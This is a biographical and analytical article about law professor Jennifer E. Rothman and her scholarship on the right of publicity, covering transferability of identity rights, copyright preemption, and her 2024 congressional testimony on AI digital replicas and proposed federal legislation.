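# Jennifer E. Rothman: career and work on the right of publicity and AI digital replicas

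## From film production to law professor

Jennifer E. Rothman is an American legal scholar who holds the Nicholas F. Gallicchio professorship at the University of Pennsylvania's law school. She mainly studies the right of publicity, a right, mainly in US state law, to stop others from using one's name, likeness, voice or other marks of identity without permission. Lawmakers now seek her advice because generative AI lets almost anyone copy a real person's voice or appearance without that person's knowledge. These realistic computer-generated versions are called digital replicas.

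One such request came from the House subcommittee responsible for intellectual property, which met in Los Angeles on February 2, 2024. According to the printed record of the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (House Judiciary Committee, 2024), the senior Democrat, Hank Johnson, raised concerns about a song that imitated the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, a robocall that imitated President Biden's, and a dental-plan advertisement with a fake Tom Hanks. Johnson noted that many states protect a right of publicity but that there is no federal one. After the hearing, the subcommittee's chair sent Rothman written questions, published as *Questions for the Record from Rep. Issa for Ms. Jennifer Rothman* (Issa, 2024). He asked whether AI had exposed gaps in existing protection, and whether Congress needed to fill them or could leave the matter to current state and federal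 law.

Rothman runs a website, Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity, that documents right of publicity laws state by state. She calls herself the leading expert on the subject, and Issa introduced her at the hearing as internationally recognized.

### Education, film work and teaching posts

Rothman was in Princeton University's class of 1991, according to the university's *Jennifer E. Rothman ’91*. *Jennifer Elise Rothman*, her profile in Justia's law professor directory, lists an AB in English and American studies. She then earned an MFA in film production at the University of Southern California, where she directed *Wanderlust*, a documentary about women long-distance truck drivers, which won awards at several festivals. She also worked in feature production at Paramount Pictures and for Castle Rock Entertainment.

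She told Loyola Lawyer (2007), the magazine of Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, that she left film because the industry had not challenged her intellectually. She also thought a law degree would open paths both inside and outside the industry. Her film training was useful in the classroom, where she saw first-year torts, the course on civil wrongs, as a series of "mini screenplays, vignettes of people's lives."

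Film work also left her with a lasting caution about recordings. In *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?*, Popp describes asking to record the call when their interview for Penn's alumni magazine began in November 2025. Nearly everyone agrees to this without a thought, but Rothman first asked whether the recording was for personal use and whether it would go online. She later explained that her film background had made her aware "for decades of how footage can be reused and misleadingly edited." Voice clones have since increased the risk, and she mentioned recent advice to remove outgoing voicemail greetings in one's own voice.

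Rothman graduated first in her class at UCLA's law school, where she was an articles editor of the law review and won a prize for her constitutional law scholarship. She then clerked for Judge Marsha S. Berzon of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and has heard publicity suits from the singers Bette Midler and Tom Waits and the television personality Vanna White. After the clerkship, she litigated entertainment and intellectual property cases in Los Angeles at the firm Irell & Manella.

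Her first full-time academic post was as an associate professor at Washington University in St. Louis. Goldman (2005) introduced her as new there in a November blog post, *Rothman on Initial Interest Confusion*. She moved to Loyola in 2007 because much of her research concerned the entertainment industry and there were things she "could not do in St. Louis." At Loyola she was first the Joseph Scott Fellow and later held the William G. Coskran chair. The courses that LMU, Loyola's parent university, lists for her include copyright, trademarks, privacy, the First Amendment, and legal issues in reality and nonfiction works.

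Penn first hired her as a visitor, from December 2020 to July 2021, to teach trademarks and a seminar on the right of publicity. She then joined the permanent faculty for the 2021–22 school year, according to Penn Carey Law's *Infusion of Talent with Five New Faculty Members*. She also has a secondary appointment at Penn's Annenberg School for Communication, which she already held when she testified in February 2024. By then she had published, among other work, a 2018 book on the right of publicity, and she had been advising on law reform since before she joined the permanent faculty.

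### What the right of publicity protects

Much of the law on the right of publicity grew out of complaints from people who did not want publicity, though the name can suggest otherwise. In 1900 a young woman named Abigail Roberson sued after finding her portrait on 25,000 flour advertisements. She had sat for the photograph for her own use. New York's highest court ruled against her in 1902, and the state legislature responded the next year with a statute that still requires written consent before anyone uses a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade.

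Most other states reached a similar result through court decisions on privacy. This branch of privacy law, called the appropriation tort, makes it a civil wrong to use another person's name or likeness for one's own benefit. Some states treat the right of publicity as a separate claim, while others use the two terms for much the same thing. In *Statement of Jennifer E. Rothman*, her written testimony to the House subcommittee, Rothman (2024) argues that the elements are essentially identical even in states that insist on the distinction. She adds that every state to consider the question has adopted some form of the right.

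California, where much of the entertainment industry works, recognizes both claims and has a statute besides. Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity's *California* sets out four things that a plaintiff must prove under the state's common law, meaning the law that judges have made case by case:

- the defendant used the plaintiff's identity;
- the use was to the defendant's advantage, commercially or otherwise;
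- the plaintiff did not consent;
- injury resulted.

The dental-plan advertisement is a simple case to test them on. Someone used an AI-generated version of Tom Hanks to promote the plan without his permission.

The first element is easy to meet, since the advertisement works only if viewers recognize Hanks. Less direct uses can also meet it. California's statute covers name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness, but federal courts have read the common law to cover anything that evokes a particular person. Vanna White, for example, won against Samsung over a robot in a blonde wig. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1803. Appropriation of Name or Likeness* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction for appropriation cases, a voice can qualify as identity if listeners can identify the plaintiff from it.

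The dental company gains an advantage by using a film star's appeal without paying for it. The advantage need not be financial. When Popp asked about students who make mocking AI videos of their teachers, Rothman replied that Pennsylvania's common law might well apply, because a student who gains followers or "cred" has gained an advantage.

Consent is harder to judge when there is a contract. The Judicial Council cites case law that courts use the ordinary rules of contract interpretation to decide what a person agreed to, so permission for one use does not automatically cover another. The rock band No Doubt had agreed to appear in the video game *Band Hero*, but a California court let the band's publicity claim proceed because the game used the members' digital performances in ways that went beyond their consent. Hanks's case does not raise this question because he had not agreed to any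 use.

For the remaining element, injury, Hanks could point to the endorsement fee he never received or to the indignity of seeming to sell a product he had not chosen. California's courts separate their two claims by the type of harm, assigning economic harm to the right of publicity and dignitary harm to the appropriation tort. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice because the same advertisement can do both kinds of harm.

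Rothman told the subcommittee that Hanks would clearly win under state publicity law, provided he faced no jurisdictional hurdle. Some state laws protect only residents. An ordinary person in the same position would have a harder time, largely because of cost. California does not require a plaintiff to be a celebrity, although its courts disagree on whether a living plaintiff's identity must have commercial value. Its statute offers $750 or the plaintiff's actual losses, plus the defendant's profits from the use. A star who lost a large fee can easily find a lawyer on those terms. Rothman pointed out to Popp that the sums such laws provide may not make a lawsuit worthwhile for someone whose likeness has no market value.

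A plaintiff who proves all four elements can still lose. The First Amendment protects much speech about real people, and courts weigh the plaintiff's claim against the public's interest in news and information. A television report on the fake dental advertisement could show the clip without Hanks's permission. For creative works, California courts ask whether the defendant has transformed the person's likeness into something new. The state's supreme court protected a comic book that used variations on real musicians, but not T-shirts with a drawing of the Three Stooges. Rothman's website calls some later decisions under this test "perplexing."

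### Copyright, trademark and preemption

Several bodies of law can apply to the Hanks advertisement at once, and they protect different things.

Copyright protects works such as books, songs, photographs and films. A work must have a human author and exist in some fixed form, such as a recording. A living person meets neither condition, so nobody can hold a copyright in Tom Hanks. The copyright in a film of him usually belongs to whoever made it, often a studio, and the owner may copy the footage and adapt it into new works. Someone who appears on screen may therefore own no copyright in the recording. If the dental company had fed clips from a Hanks film into its software, the studio might have a copyright claim over the clips, while Hanks's own complaint would be based on the use of his identity.

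Trademark law covers the signs buyers use to recognize where goods come from. Rothman (2005) argued in *Initial Interest Confusion* that its proper and original purpose was the narrow one of protecting consumers from deceptive business practices. Federal trademark law also supports claims of false endorsement, and Hanks could bring one on the ground that viewers would think he backed the plan. The right of publicity does not depend on anyone being fooled. If the company had stated in a caption that the man on screen was computer-generated and had no link to Hanks, a false endorsement claim would be harder to make, but the publicity claim would survive because the company would still be using his likeness without permission.

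These differences matter most when the defendant owns a copyright. Copyright is federal law and the right of publicity is state law. Federal law can displace, or preempt, a state-law claim that conflicts with it or covers the same ground. A studio that reuses its own footage can argue that an actor's publicity claim is really an attempt to control a copyrighted work, which federal law leaves to the copyright owner.

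Courts have not answered that argument consistently. In her interview with Popp, Rothman described the dispute over a chain of airport bars modeled on the sitcom *Cheers*, with animatronic robots based on the characters Norm and Cliff. Paramount, which held the rights to the show, had authorized the bars, but the actors George Wendt and John Ratzenberger sued. In 1997 the Ninth Circuit let their claims proceed because they objected to the use of their faces, which Paramount's copyright did not cover. A jury would have to decide whether the robots looked like them. The same year, however, a federal trial court in Illinois held that copyright law preempted claims by performers in the game *Mortal Kombat*. The makers had recorded their performances for the arcade version and then reanimated them for home versions.

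California courts sometimes find preemption when the defendant is the exclusive copyright holder, but otherwise let the publicity claim stand. The defense would give little help to an advertiser that owns no footage of Hanks, but a film studio with decades of his performances in its archive would have a much better argument and could also build a far more convincing replica.

### Transferring a right and licensing it

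The person suing need not be the person depicted, because some states allow ownership of publicity rights to pass to someone else. Rothman uses "identity-holder" for the person whose name, likeness or voice is at issue, to distinguish that person from anyone who has acquired rights in it.

A license gives permission. If Hanks licensed his likeness to the dental company for one advertisement, the company could run that advertisement, but he would still own the right. He could refuse the next request, or sue if the company went beyond what he had allowed. Licenses are often much broader, and people grant them without much thought. Rothman gives the example of social media terms of service, which include a license for the company to use whatever a person uploads. This license is non-exclusive, so the user can still give the same permission to others.

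A transfer, also called an assignment, changes who owns the rights. If Hanks transferred his publicity rights to a studio, the studio could authorize the dental advertisement. Hanks might have no publicity claim even if he hated the ad, because only the studio's consent would be needed. He might even need the studio's permission to endorse a product himself.

Such transfers are routine in copyright and seldom cause problems. Novelists, for example, are usually happy to assign the rights in a book to a publisher, which prints and sells it. But because a face and a voice, unlike a book, can't be separated from the person, whoever owns the rights to them may be able to make that person appear to say or do things that never happened. California's courts have nevertheless held that a living person's right of publicity is assignable, most notably in the 2014 case *Timed Out v. Youabian*. Rothman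 had argued two years earlier that the law should not allow this.

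## The case against treating identity as property, 2002 to 2022

Rothman's objection to selling identity rights grew out of a decade of work on the limits of intellectual property. In *Copyright Preemption and the Right of Publicity* (2002), she argued that performers who agree to appear in a film or recording should not be able to use state publicity law to block its later licensing. She also warned that giving others control of people's names and likenesses would turn those people into "puppets with advertisers controlling the strings." *The Questionable Use of Custom in Intellectual Property* (2007) criticized letting an industry's habits determine how far intellectual property rights extend. In *Liberating Copyright* (2010), she argued that the constitutional right to liberty, and not only free speech, should protect some uses of copyrighted works that matter to a person's identity. She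 objected that the actress Brooke Shields had to get permission to print childhood photographs of herself in her autobiography.

### Why identity should stay with the person

By 2012 most lawyers thought that people could sell their publicity rights. J. Thomas McCarthy, who wrote the leading treatise, said that nobody had ever seriously questioned it. Georgia's supreme court had said that if people could not freely assign the right, it "could hardly be called a 'right.'" Rothman (2012) questioned this view in *The Inalienable Right of Publicity*, using "inalienable" to mean that the right cannot pass to another owner.

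Rothman began by distinguishing the identity-holder from the "publicity-holder," her term for whoever owns the right of publicity. Courts had tended to assume that the two want the same things, but she thought they often do not.

Her main argument is that transferring the right of publicity to a company defeats the right's purpose. The right is usually justified on the grounds that people should control how others present them to the public, that they deserve the rewards of building a valuable image, and that advertisers should not profit from someone's face without paying. These reasons all concern the identity-holder, but once a company owns the right, it makes the choices and keeps the money.

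Rothman also thinks that nobody can transfer the right completely, because the seller's conduct still affects its value. At their peak, Tiger Woods's endorsements earned him an estimated $40 million to $60 million a year. Scandals then destroyed much of his image's commercial value almost overnight. If an outside company had owned his publicity rights, Woods could still have destroyed their value. He would also have had less reason to be careful, since much of the loss would have fallen on the company.

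The argument from liberty relies on a comparison with the rights to vote and to speak, which American law does not let people sell. People can give up some of their freedom for a limited purpose, as government employees do when they accept restrictions on what they may say, but nobody else acquires the right. Rothman wants the right of publicity to work the same way.

Under her proposal, a living person could grant licenses but not transfer ownership. A license would have to cover a particular use for a limited time, such as baseball cards for no more than three years. For children, she suggested either an independent review of the contract or a chance to reclaim the rights as adults. An actor who consented to appear in a film could not object to its distribution thirty years later, but he could object if the studio digitally reanimated him for a sequel without asking again.

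Rothman can make this argument without denying that the right of publicity is property. The law restricts the sale of many things that people own or control, including human organs. She objects to lawyers assuming that the right's owner can sell it just because they call it property.

### Creditors, spouses and companies

Rothman's clearest example of what a transfer could do was the dispute over O.J. Simpson's right of publicity. A civil court had found the former football star liable for the deaths of Ronald Goldman and Nicole Brown Simpson and awarded $33.5 million, which he vowed never to pay. Goldman's estate asked a California court to transfer Simpson's right of publicity to it to help satisfy the debt. In 2006 the judge refused, comparing such a transfer to "involuntary servitude." The Goldman family did, however, receive the copyright in Simpson's book *If I Did It*.

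Rothman argued that if the estate had won, the Goldmans could have sold T-shirts with Simpson's photograph and the words "I Did It," or put a digital version of him in advertisements. They could also have tried to stop him from making public appearances. The same rule would apply to any debtor. Rothman would let creditors collect what a debtor earns from his name and face, but not decide how he uses them.

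Divorce courts have been similarly reluctant to hand over control. Courts in New York and New Jersey have treated "celebrity goodwill," roughly the earning power that comes with fame, as marital property. The New York case concerned the opera singer Frederica von Stade, whose husband had contributed to her career. But Rothman found that, as of 2012, no court had given a former spouse the power to license the other's identity or valued the goodwill precisely enough to award a share of it.

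The law professors Melissa Jacoby and Diane Zimmerman thought this reluctance was unfair. They argued that if celebrities can sell their publicity rights when it suits them, creditors should be able to seize those rights. They accepted that a bankrupt celebrity might lose control of her public image, but considered this tolerable as long as nobody forced her to perform.

Rothman agreed about the unfairness but concluded instead that the right should be less transferable for everyone. She also thought the burden was heavier than Jacoby and Zimmerman supposed. A film producer needs permission to use an actor's likeness, and might not hire an actor whose creditor could refuse it. She added that computer animation could leave audiences unable to tell a licensed image from a forced performance.

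Voluntary sales are harder to object to. On the freedom-of-contract view, adults should be free to sell, especially since a complete transfer may bring a higher price than a license. Contract law already offers some protection against fraud, duress and grossly unfair terms.

Rothman accepts that her rule would cost some people money. She defends it in principle with John Stuart Mill's argument that freedom does not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that was supposed to justify it. She also thinks the loss would be modest, since people can earn a good deal from short licenses. Baseball players were collecting fees from several companies before any court had described a transferable right of publicity.

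Rothman also doubts that contract law would protect people from bad deals. In *Cepeda v. Swift* (1968), a company held exclusive rights to use a baseball player's name and picture on sporting goods. The court let the company authorize a meat processor to use them in an advertisement over his objections. McCarthy himself concluded that contract law would rarely stop even a total and permanent transfer.

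The comparison with slavery is weaker for a long license than for a permanent sale, and Rothman acknowledges that actual enslavement is a far greater harm. She considers exclusive licenses a difficult question. She might allow one if it were narrow and short, and the company could sue for damages but could not stop the person from using their own identity.

Her evidence about bargaining power is more persuasive. College athletes alleged that the NCAA, which runs college sports, made them permanently sign away the commercial use of their images in order to play. An aspiring singer is in no position to negotiate a release like the one for the television show *America's Got Talent*, which took exclusive, perpetual rights to contestants' names, likenesses and voices. It also let the producers stop former contestants from publicizing themselves or their acts.

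Rothman returned to the subject in a lecture at Columbia Law School in October 2018, published as *The Right of Publicity’s Intellectual Property Turn* (Rothman 2019). By then some scholars had answered that no court would enforce the transfer of a person's identity. Rothman replied that it was dangerous to pass laws in the hope that judges would not apply them, though she conceded that the worst cases had not yet happened in public. She was more puzzled by the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, which had lobbied for a New York bill that would make the right freely transferable. She thought that the union's top earners might gain from tax advantages but that most members would lose.

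### The disputed history of the right

In *The Right of Publicity* (2018), Rothman explains how the right became transferable and seeks to limit it by correcting the story of its origins.

In the book, Rothman rejected the usual account of how the right of publicity began. That account says a federal appeals court invented it as a property right in 1953, in a case about baseball cards, *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum*, because privacy law protected people from hurt feelings and didn't help celebrities who wanted publicity and only minded not being paid. Rothman herself had written in 2012 that the court "created" the right.

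The flour advertisements that used Abigail Roberson's portrait, and the New York statute that followed in 1903, already look like publicity law. So does *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance* (1905), in which Paolo Pavesich sued over the use of his photograph to sell life insurance. Georgia's supreme court ruled for him and became the first state high court to recognize a common-law right of privacy. Writers of the period often described privacy as a right to stop "unwarranted publicity." Portable cameras had made unwanted publicity worse, and manufacturers advertised models that could photograph people without their noticing.

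Roberson and Pavesich were private people, so their cases alone would not refute the usual story, but Rothman found that celebrities won money under the same law. The actor Felicite Skiff Riddle recovered $3,000 in 1908 for an advertisement that used her image. Jack Binns, a telegraph operator famous for saving lives at sea, won $12,500 over a film in which an actor played him. Binns was not avoiding attention, since he was then appearing in a Coney Island show based on the rescue.

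She then went through the *Haelan* trial record and the judges' files. Two gum companies were fighting over players who had signed contracts with both, and no player was a party to the case. The complaint contained no privacy or publicity claim. On appeal, Haelan claimed that Topps had induced players to break exclusive agreements.

Topps answered that the players had only promised not to sue Haelan for invading their privacy, which gave Haelan nothing to enforce against a competitor. Judge Jerome Frank replied that even if so, a person also had a "right of publicity" and could grant it exclusively. Rothman reads the passage as a fallback that rested on a mistake about New York law. A year earlier, a New York court had allowed a privacy claim by baseball players whose pictures had appeared on popcorn containers without permission. A federal court also cannot change state law, and New York's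 highest court held in 1984 that the state had no separate common-law right of publicity.

This part of Rothman's history is well documented, but her explanation of why the mistaken reading spread is more circumstantial. Melville Nimmer was a lawyer for Paramount Pictures when his 1954 article promoted *Haelan* as something new. California courts had recently struck down the long contracts that tied actors to studios, and a transferable right would have given the studios another means of control. One of Nimmer's examples was a studio stopping an actress from appearing in bathing suit advertisements. He also wanted animals such as Lassie to have the right, which would mainly have helped their employers. These examples fit Rothman's account of his motives, but she notes that he also hoped for an academic career and wanted to write something influential.

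In Rothman's account, the decisive change was the US Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting*. An Ohio television station had shown Hugo Zacchini's entire fifteen-second human cannonball act on the evening news. Ohio's supreme court had treated his claim as an invasion of privacy claim. The US Supreme Court insisted that it was about publicity, ruled 5–4 that the First Amendment did not protect the broadcast, and compared the right to patents and copyrights. Since owners can sell those and leave them to their heirs, the comparison encouraged courts and legislatures to treat identity the same way. Elvis Presley died later that year, and the new reasoning was soon used in lawsuits over who owned his image.

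Pavis (2020), in *[Guest book review] ‘The Right of Publicity’*, called Rothman's book a "must read" and credited her with debunking a number of myths. Lemley (2019), in *Privacy, Property, and Publicity*, agreed with her about the problems of modern publicity law but disagreed that the history supported a narrower right. He pointed out that the old privacy right was itself a kind of property.

Rothman does not deny this. Tushnet (2018), in *From Yale Law School’s Abrams Institute for Freedom of Expression*, reported a talk in which she said the key shift was from a personal right to a transferable one, not from privacy to property. That answers Lemley on transferability, but it is a weaker answer on scope because some early privacy law was very broad. In 1899 California restricted the publication of portraits and unflattering caricatures, and in 1936 a bullfighter won $5,000 because a newsreel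 had shown his public performance. The history gives good support for keeping identity rights with the person, but much less for giving others more freedom to speak about that person.

Defenders of a separate property right, such as Sheldon Halpern, have argued that the market value of an identity can be separated from its emotional value. A related proposal would split the right into a commercial part that the person could sell and a dignitary part that she would always keep. Rothman objects that one advertisement can affect both. A buyer of the commercial part could still put the person's face on a product she despises.

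### Free speech after *Zacchini*

Treating identity like copyright also made it harder to defend speech about real people. Laws that restrict speech because of its content usually face strict review under the First Amendment. Courts review copyright law more leniently, partly because it is meant to encourage new works and partly because they consider copying less original. Rothman calls this leniency the "IP exception."

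Rothman argues that publicity rights are harder to justify than copyright. Famous actors and athletes already have good reasons to work, including large salaries, so controlling the use of their names gives them little extra incentive. Copyright law has a general fair use defense, while many state publicity laws have no exemptions.

In *The First Amendment and the Right(s) of Publicity* (2020), Rothman and Robert Post, a law professor at Yale, proposed a way to sort out the resulting case law. They blamed the confusion on a failure to state exactly what interest the right serves. People bring publicity claims to protect different interests, and the reasons for restricting speech differ accordingly. They separated these interests so that courts could see what was at stake in each case, though they did not promise "a mechanical algorithm" for deciding it.

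*Zacchini* shows the trouble with using one justification for every claim. The majority worried that a performer would lose the chance to charge for his act. Two nights before the oral argument, Justice Harry Blackmun had attended a symphony whose program prohibited recording equipment. He feared that a ruling for the station would let broadcasters show whole concerts without permission.

This concern would not have applied if the station had shown a still photograph of Zacchini while reporting that he was at the fair. It also would not have applied to Abigail Roberson, who had no act to sell and complained mainly of distress. Yet the decision became an influential precedent for applying publicity law to speech other than advertising. The parties settled on the second day of trial, before anyone had determined whether the broadcast helped or hurt Zacchini's career.

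### The identity thicket

States also differ on whom the right of publicity protects, what counts as a violation and which uses are exempt. Rothman created her Roadmap website to help people understand these differences. The site also has news about court cases, proposed legislation and scholarship.

Even within one state, several laws may give different people rights in the same identity. Rothman calls this overlap the identity thicket and examines it in *Navigating the Identity Thicket*, a 2022 article in the Harvard Law Review. The article covers publicity rights, preemption, and trademark law, which she connects with the protection of personality. Trademark law is relevant because a person's name or face can also identify a product.

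In her Columbia lecture, Rothman used a hypothetical to show how these rights can conflict. If the singer Ariana Grande, who is vegan, had permanently assigned her right of publicity to her first manager, he could license her image for a lunch meat advertisement and stop her from appearing in one for tofu. He might even approve new songs made from recordings of her voice.

Grande could try to stop the meat advertisement with a federal claim for false endorsement, which she would keep even after transferring her publicity rights. But Rothman thinks it is unclear whether an endorsement is legally false when the owner of those rights has approved it. For the new songs, the manager might also need permission from the recordings' copyright owner. If publicity rights could not be transferred, the manager could not claim to own Grande's, but that would not settle the conflict between her and the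 copyright owner.

In some of those conflicts, Rothman sides with the copyright owner. She thinks the Ninth Circuit should not have let the *Cheers* actors pursue their claims over the airport robots, because the owner of the show had the right to authorize new works based on its characters. She argues that writers and producers should not have to change a character's body type or hair color to avoid a lawsuit from the actor who played him. But she does not think the copyright owner should always prevail, because a contract may limit what the owner can do with a performance, and a new use may go beyond anything the performer agreed to.

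## AI voice clones and the testimony to Congress, 2023 to 2024

In April 2023 a songwriter used an AI model to produce "Heart on My Sleeve," a new song with vocals that sounded like Drake and The Weeknd. Neither singer knew about it before its release. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the song drew more than fifteen million views on social media and 600,000 listens on Spotify. Universal Music Group got the platforms to take it down by claiming copyright infringement. Harvey Mason Jr., who heads the Recording Academy, later told Congress that this worked only because the song contained a sample of an earlier recording. Universal could not have used the same procedure if the song had copied only the voices.

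### From a viral song to two bills

On July 12, 2023, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI and copyright, but much of the discussion was about the right of publicity. Three senators supported a federal version. One of them, Christopher Coons, played an AI-generated song in the style of Frank Sinatra, after getting permission to use Sinatra's voice. Universal's general counsel wanted protection against imitations of its artists' voices and vocal styles. Adobe proposed a narrower law against intentionally using AI tools to impersonate an artist's work for commercial gain.

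Rothman did not testify at the Senate hearing but published a commentary on it two weeks later. In *Federal Right of Publicity Takes Center Stage in Senate Hearing on AI*, Rothman (2023) warned that a transferable right could harm the performers it was meant to help. SAG-AFTRA was then on strike, partly to stop studios from recording an actor once and using AI to create further performances. Rothman also disagreed with a witness who wanted ordinary people to have the right but opposed statutory damages, which courts can award without proof of financial loss. She thought many people would be unable to find a lawyer without such damages.

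That September she sent Congress two pages of suggestions on transferability, ordinary people, free speech, state law, copyright and the liability of online platforms, which she described in *Submission to Congress in Wake of AI Concerns* (Rothman 2023). In October she sent comments to the Copyright Office, which she summarized in *Comments Submitted to Copyright Office on the Right of Publicity and AI* (Rothman 2023). She distinguished four ways generative AI can use someone's identity. Developers can train a model on recordings of a person or use the person to advertise it. Users can type the person's name into a prompt, and the model can produce a convincing imitation. She concentrated on the imitations, which were also Congress's main concern.

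By then Coons and other senators had circulated a discussion draft of the NO FAKES Act. It would have given people a right to authorize digital replicas of their voice or appearance, and that right would have lasted until 70 years after their death. For a license to be valid, the draft set conditions on how people made the deal, such as whether they had a lawyer, but no limit on how long the license could last.

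The No AI FRAUD Act, which House members introduced in January 2024, went further, expressly allowing people to transfer the rights to their voice and likeness during their lifetime. Adults would need a lawyer and a written agreement, and a court would have to approve a minor's contract. The bill also targeted services designed to clone particular people. Both proposals would have left state laws in place and made people liable for knowingly distributing unauthorized replicas. The Senate draft exempted listed uses such as news, parody and documentaries, while the House bill told courts to weigh the public interest against the individual's right.

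### Existing law and its limits

The House subcommittee asked Rothman to comment on both proposals at its February 2024 hearing. In her written statement to the House Judiciary Committee, she first argued that existing law covered most of the imitations that worried Congress.

Many of Rothman's examples predated generative AI. The makers of the 1989 sequel to *Back to the Future* replaced Crispin Glover with another actor in makeup and a prosthetic mask, and combined the new actor's scenes with old footage of Glover. Glover sued, and the case settled. Drake and The Weeknd could likewise sue over "Heart on My Sleeve" under state publicity law and federal trademark law. Rothman concluded that the bar for passing any new law should be high.

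Testimony by the country singer Lainey Wilson showed why a good legal claim may not be enough. Advertisers had used her voice and image to sell weight-loss gummies, and whenever her team got one advertisement removed, another appeared. Rothman thought Wilson could win lawsuits over the advertisements, but agreed that removing them one at a time did not stop new ones. When Rothman herself complained that someone was impersonating her online, nothing happened, but when she complained that someone was using her copyrighted image, the image came down immediately.

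Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is part of the explanation. This federal law protects websites from most liability for what their users post, with an exception for intellectual property. Copyright clearly falls within the exception, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether state publicity claims do.

The Copyright Office later found gaps in state law. Some states require proof that a person's identity has commercial value, and some give little or no protection to voices. It also said state publicity laws typically cover only commercial uses and so do not address deepfake pornography. Rothman had been more optimistic, telling the subcommittee that New Jersey teenagers whose faces appeared in AI-generated pornography probably had successful claims under state law. Her argument that existing law is adequate is more convincing for fake advertisements and songs, where someone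 is selling something, than for images that classmates share to humiliate a student.

### Who would own the voice

Rothman then applied her 2012 argument against transferability to AI. She asked the subcommittee to imagine that Taylor Swift's first record label, Big Machine, had acquired permanent rights to her voice and likeness when she was young. The label could release songs in Swift's voice that she had never written or sung, and send a hologram of her on tour. It could even sue Swift for recording and performing her own new songs.

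The House bill would have allowed the transfer this example depends on, but it is less certain that it would have allowed the example's lawsuit against Swift. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, the bill defined a digital voice replica as audio that the person "did not actually perform." A recording of Swift actually singing seems to fall outside that definition, although the bill's language on visual depictions was less clear.

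Wilson backed the bill, but her experience supported Rothman's concern about bargaining power. Asked whether companies would have pressed her to sign away such rights when she was starting out, she said, "Oh, for sure." Mason pointed to the requirement that a lawyer be involved and said that families should be free to make different business arrangements. Rothman replied that a new artist would struggle to pay a lawyer and would still be in a weak position to refuse.

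Representative Matt Gaetz objected on behalf of people who have a choice about selling their voices. According to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript, he asked why he should not be able to sell his voice to a robot, let it say anything, and buy a sailboat with the money. He doubted that he really owned his voice if he could not sell it.

Rothman's earlier work had answered this kind of objection mainly by appealing to the seller's liberty. With AI, she could also appeal to the audience's interests, because people who heard the robot would not know whether Gaetz had approved what it was saying. A very broad license would cause the same problem, so she wanted each license to cover a specific performance or set of performances and to leave the person in control of the replica's words and actions.

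The case for a ban on transfers depends mostly on the argument about liberty, because a law could prevent deception without a ban by requiring a clear notice that a performance is artificial. Rothman said that Swift could send holograms on tour if she wanted to and audiences knew what they were getting.

Rothman suggested that a record label could have the right to sue over misuse of an artist's voice in a particular AI-generated recording while the artist was under contract. The label could then protect its investment without owning the voice.

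### What a federal law could add

Mason argued that only Congress could solve the problem, because state laws were inconsistent and out of date, and many states had none. Christopher Mohr, president of the Software and Information Industry Association, was more worried that Congress would pass something too broad. He said that identity laws group several different harms together and that courts would review them as restrictions on speech. He wanted any law to address a specific harm and leave room for expressive works. He thought Congress should act on sexually explicit deepfakes. His association took no position on the House bill or the NO FAKES Act.

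Rothman saw some value in a federal law, though more for making the rules consistent than for dealing with AI. To achieve that, Congress would have to replace state publicity laws, as it has done with copyright. Adding a federal right on top of them would make the identity thicket worse. She proposed applying the new law only to the future so that it would not upset existing contracts. It could also:

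- let anyone sue, whether or not their identity has commercial value, with statutory damages and fees large enough to interest lawyers;
- make clear that Section 230 does not block publicity claims;
- prohibit transfers and limit licenses, including under state law;
- set out clear exceptions for free speech, since courts were using at least five different approaches.

Musicians would remain free to record cover songs and to work in another artist's style, as long as listeners were not confused about who was singing. A copyright owner could use a performance in related ways that the performer would have expected when agreeing to appear. The owner could not create an entirely new performance that replaced the performer and misled the public, or put old footage in an unrelated advertisement.

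These limits would address some of Mohr's concerns, but a general right of publicity would still be much broader than the targeted laws he preferred. After the hearing, Rothman wrote in *House Hearing on AI Takes Seriously the Dangers of Transferring Rights* (2024) that members seemed interested in revising both proposals to keep people from losing the rights to their own voices.

### The Copyright Office's recommendations

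In July 2024 the Copyright Office concluded that the country urgently needed a federal law on digital replicas. It recommended a right for everyone, limited to replicas that are difficult to distinguish from reality. Under its proposal, people could license this right but not assign it.

Universal and the International Trademark Association had argued that the right should be as transferable as other intellectual property. The Office considered the right a mixture of property and privacy, and noted that people can waive or license privacy rights but almost never assign them. It suggested limiting most licenses to five or ten years. After a license expired, a record label could keep selling recordings it had already made with a singer's replica, but would need another agreement to make new ones.

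This is close to Rothman's position, and the Office cited her comments on both assignment and the length of licenses. It also cited others who had raised similar concerns, including the law professor Lisa Ramsey and the singer FKA twigs. The citations show that the Office considered Rothman's arguments, but not that she changed the outcome. The Office disagreed with her on state law, recommending a federal minimum that states could exceed.

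In a lecture that November, *Copyrighting People*, Rothman (2024) said that the report framed the problem in copyright terms and failed to consider people's autonomy, livelihood and dignity, or the danger of deception. This seems too harsh, because the Office had written that a new right should give priority to artists' livelihoods, the dignity of living people and protecting the public from fraud.

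### Rights after death

The February hearing opened with a fake performance by Johnny Cash, who died in 2003. The subcommittee's chair, Darrell Issa, asked how to compensate Cash's estate for such uses. In their 2024 article "Postmortem Privacy," Rothman and Anita Allen, a privacy scholar at Penn, argued that a postmortem right should primarily serve the dead person's own wishes and let those close to them limit commercial use in the aftermath of the death. It should not exist to enrich relatives or unrelated companies, or to encourage a market in dead celebrities.

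On Allen and Rothman's reasoning, a postmortem right should probably be much shorter than copyright, which usually lasts for 70 years after an author's death, and should not last longer for heirs who exploit it. Under the No AI FRAUD Act, commercial use could extend the right well beyond the initial ten years. The Copyright Office thought a postmortem right unnecessary for its main purposes, but suggested that if Congress wanted one, it should start with a term of less than twenty years and perhaps allow extensions for continued commercial use. By the same reasoning, even this modest version would favor families that sell the use of a dead relative's identity over those that want to be left alone.

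Tax law can create similar pressure, because a family may have to sell uses of a dead person's identity to pay any estate tax on its value. The comedian Robin Williams worked with his estate lawyer to avoid this. Rothman told Congress that families who want to limit commercial use should be exempt.

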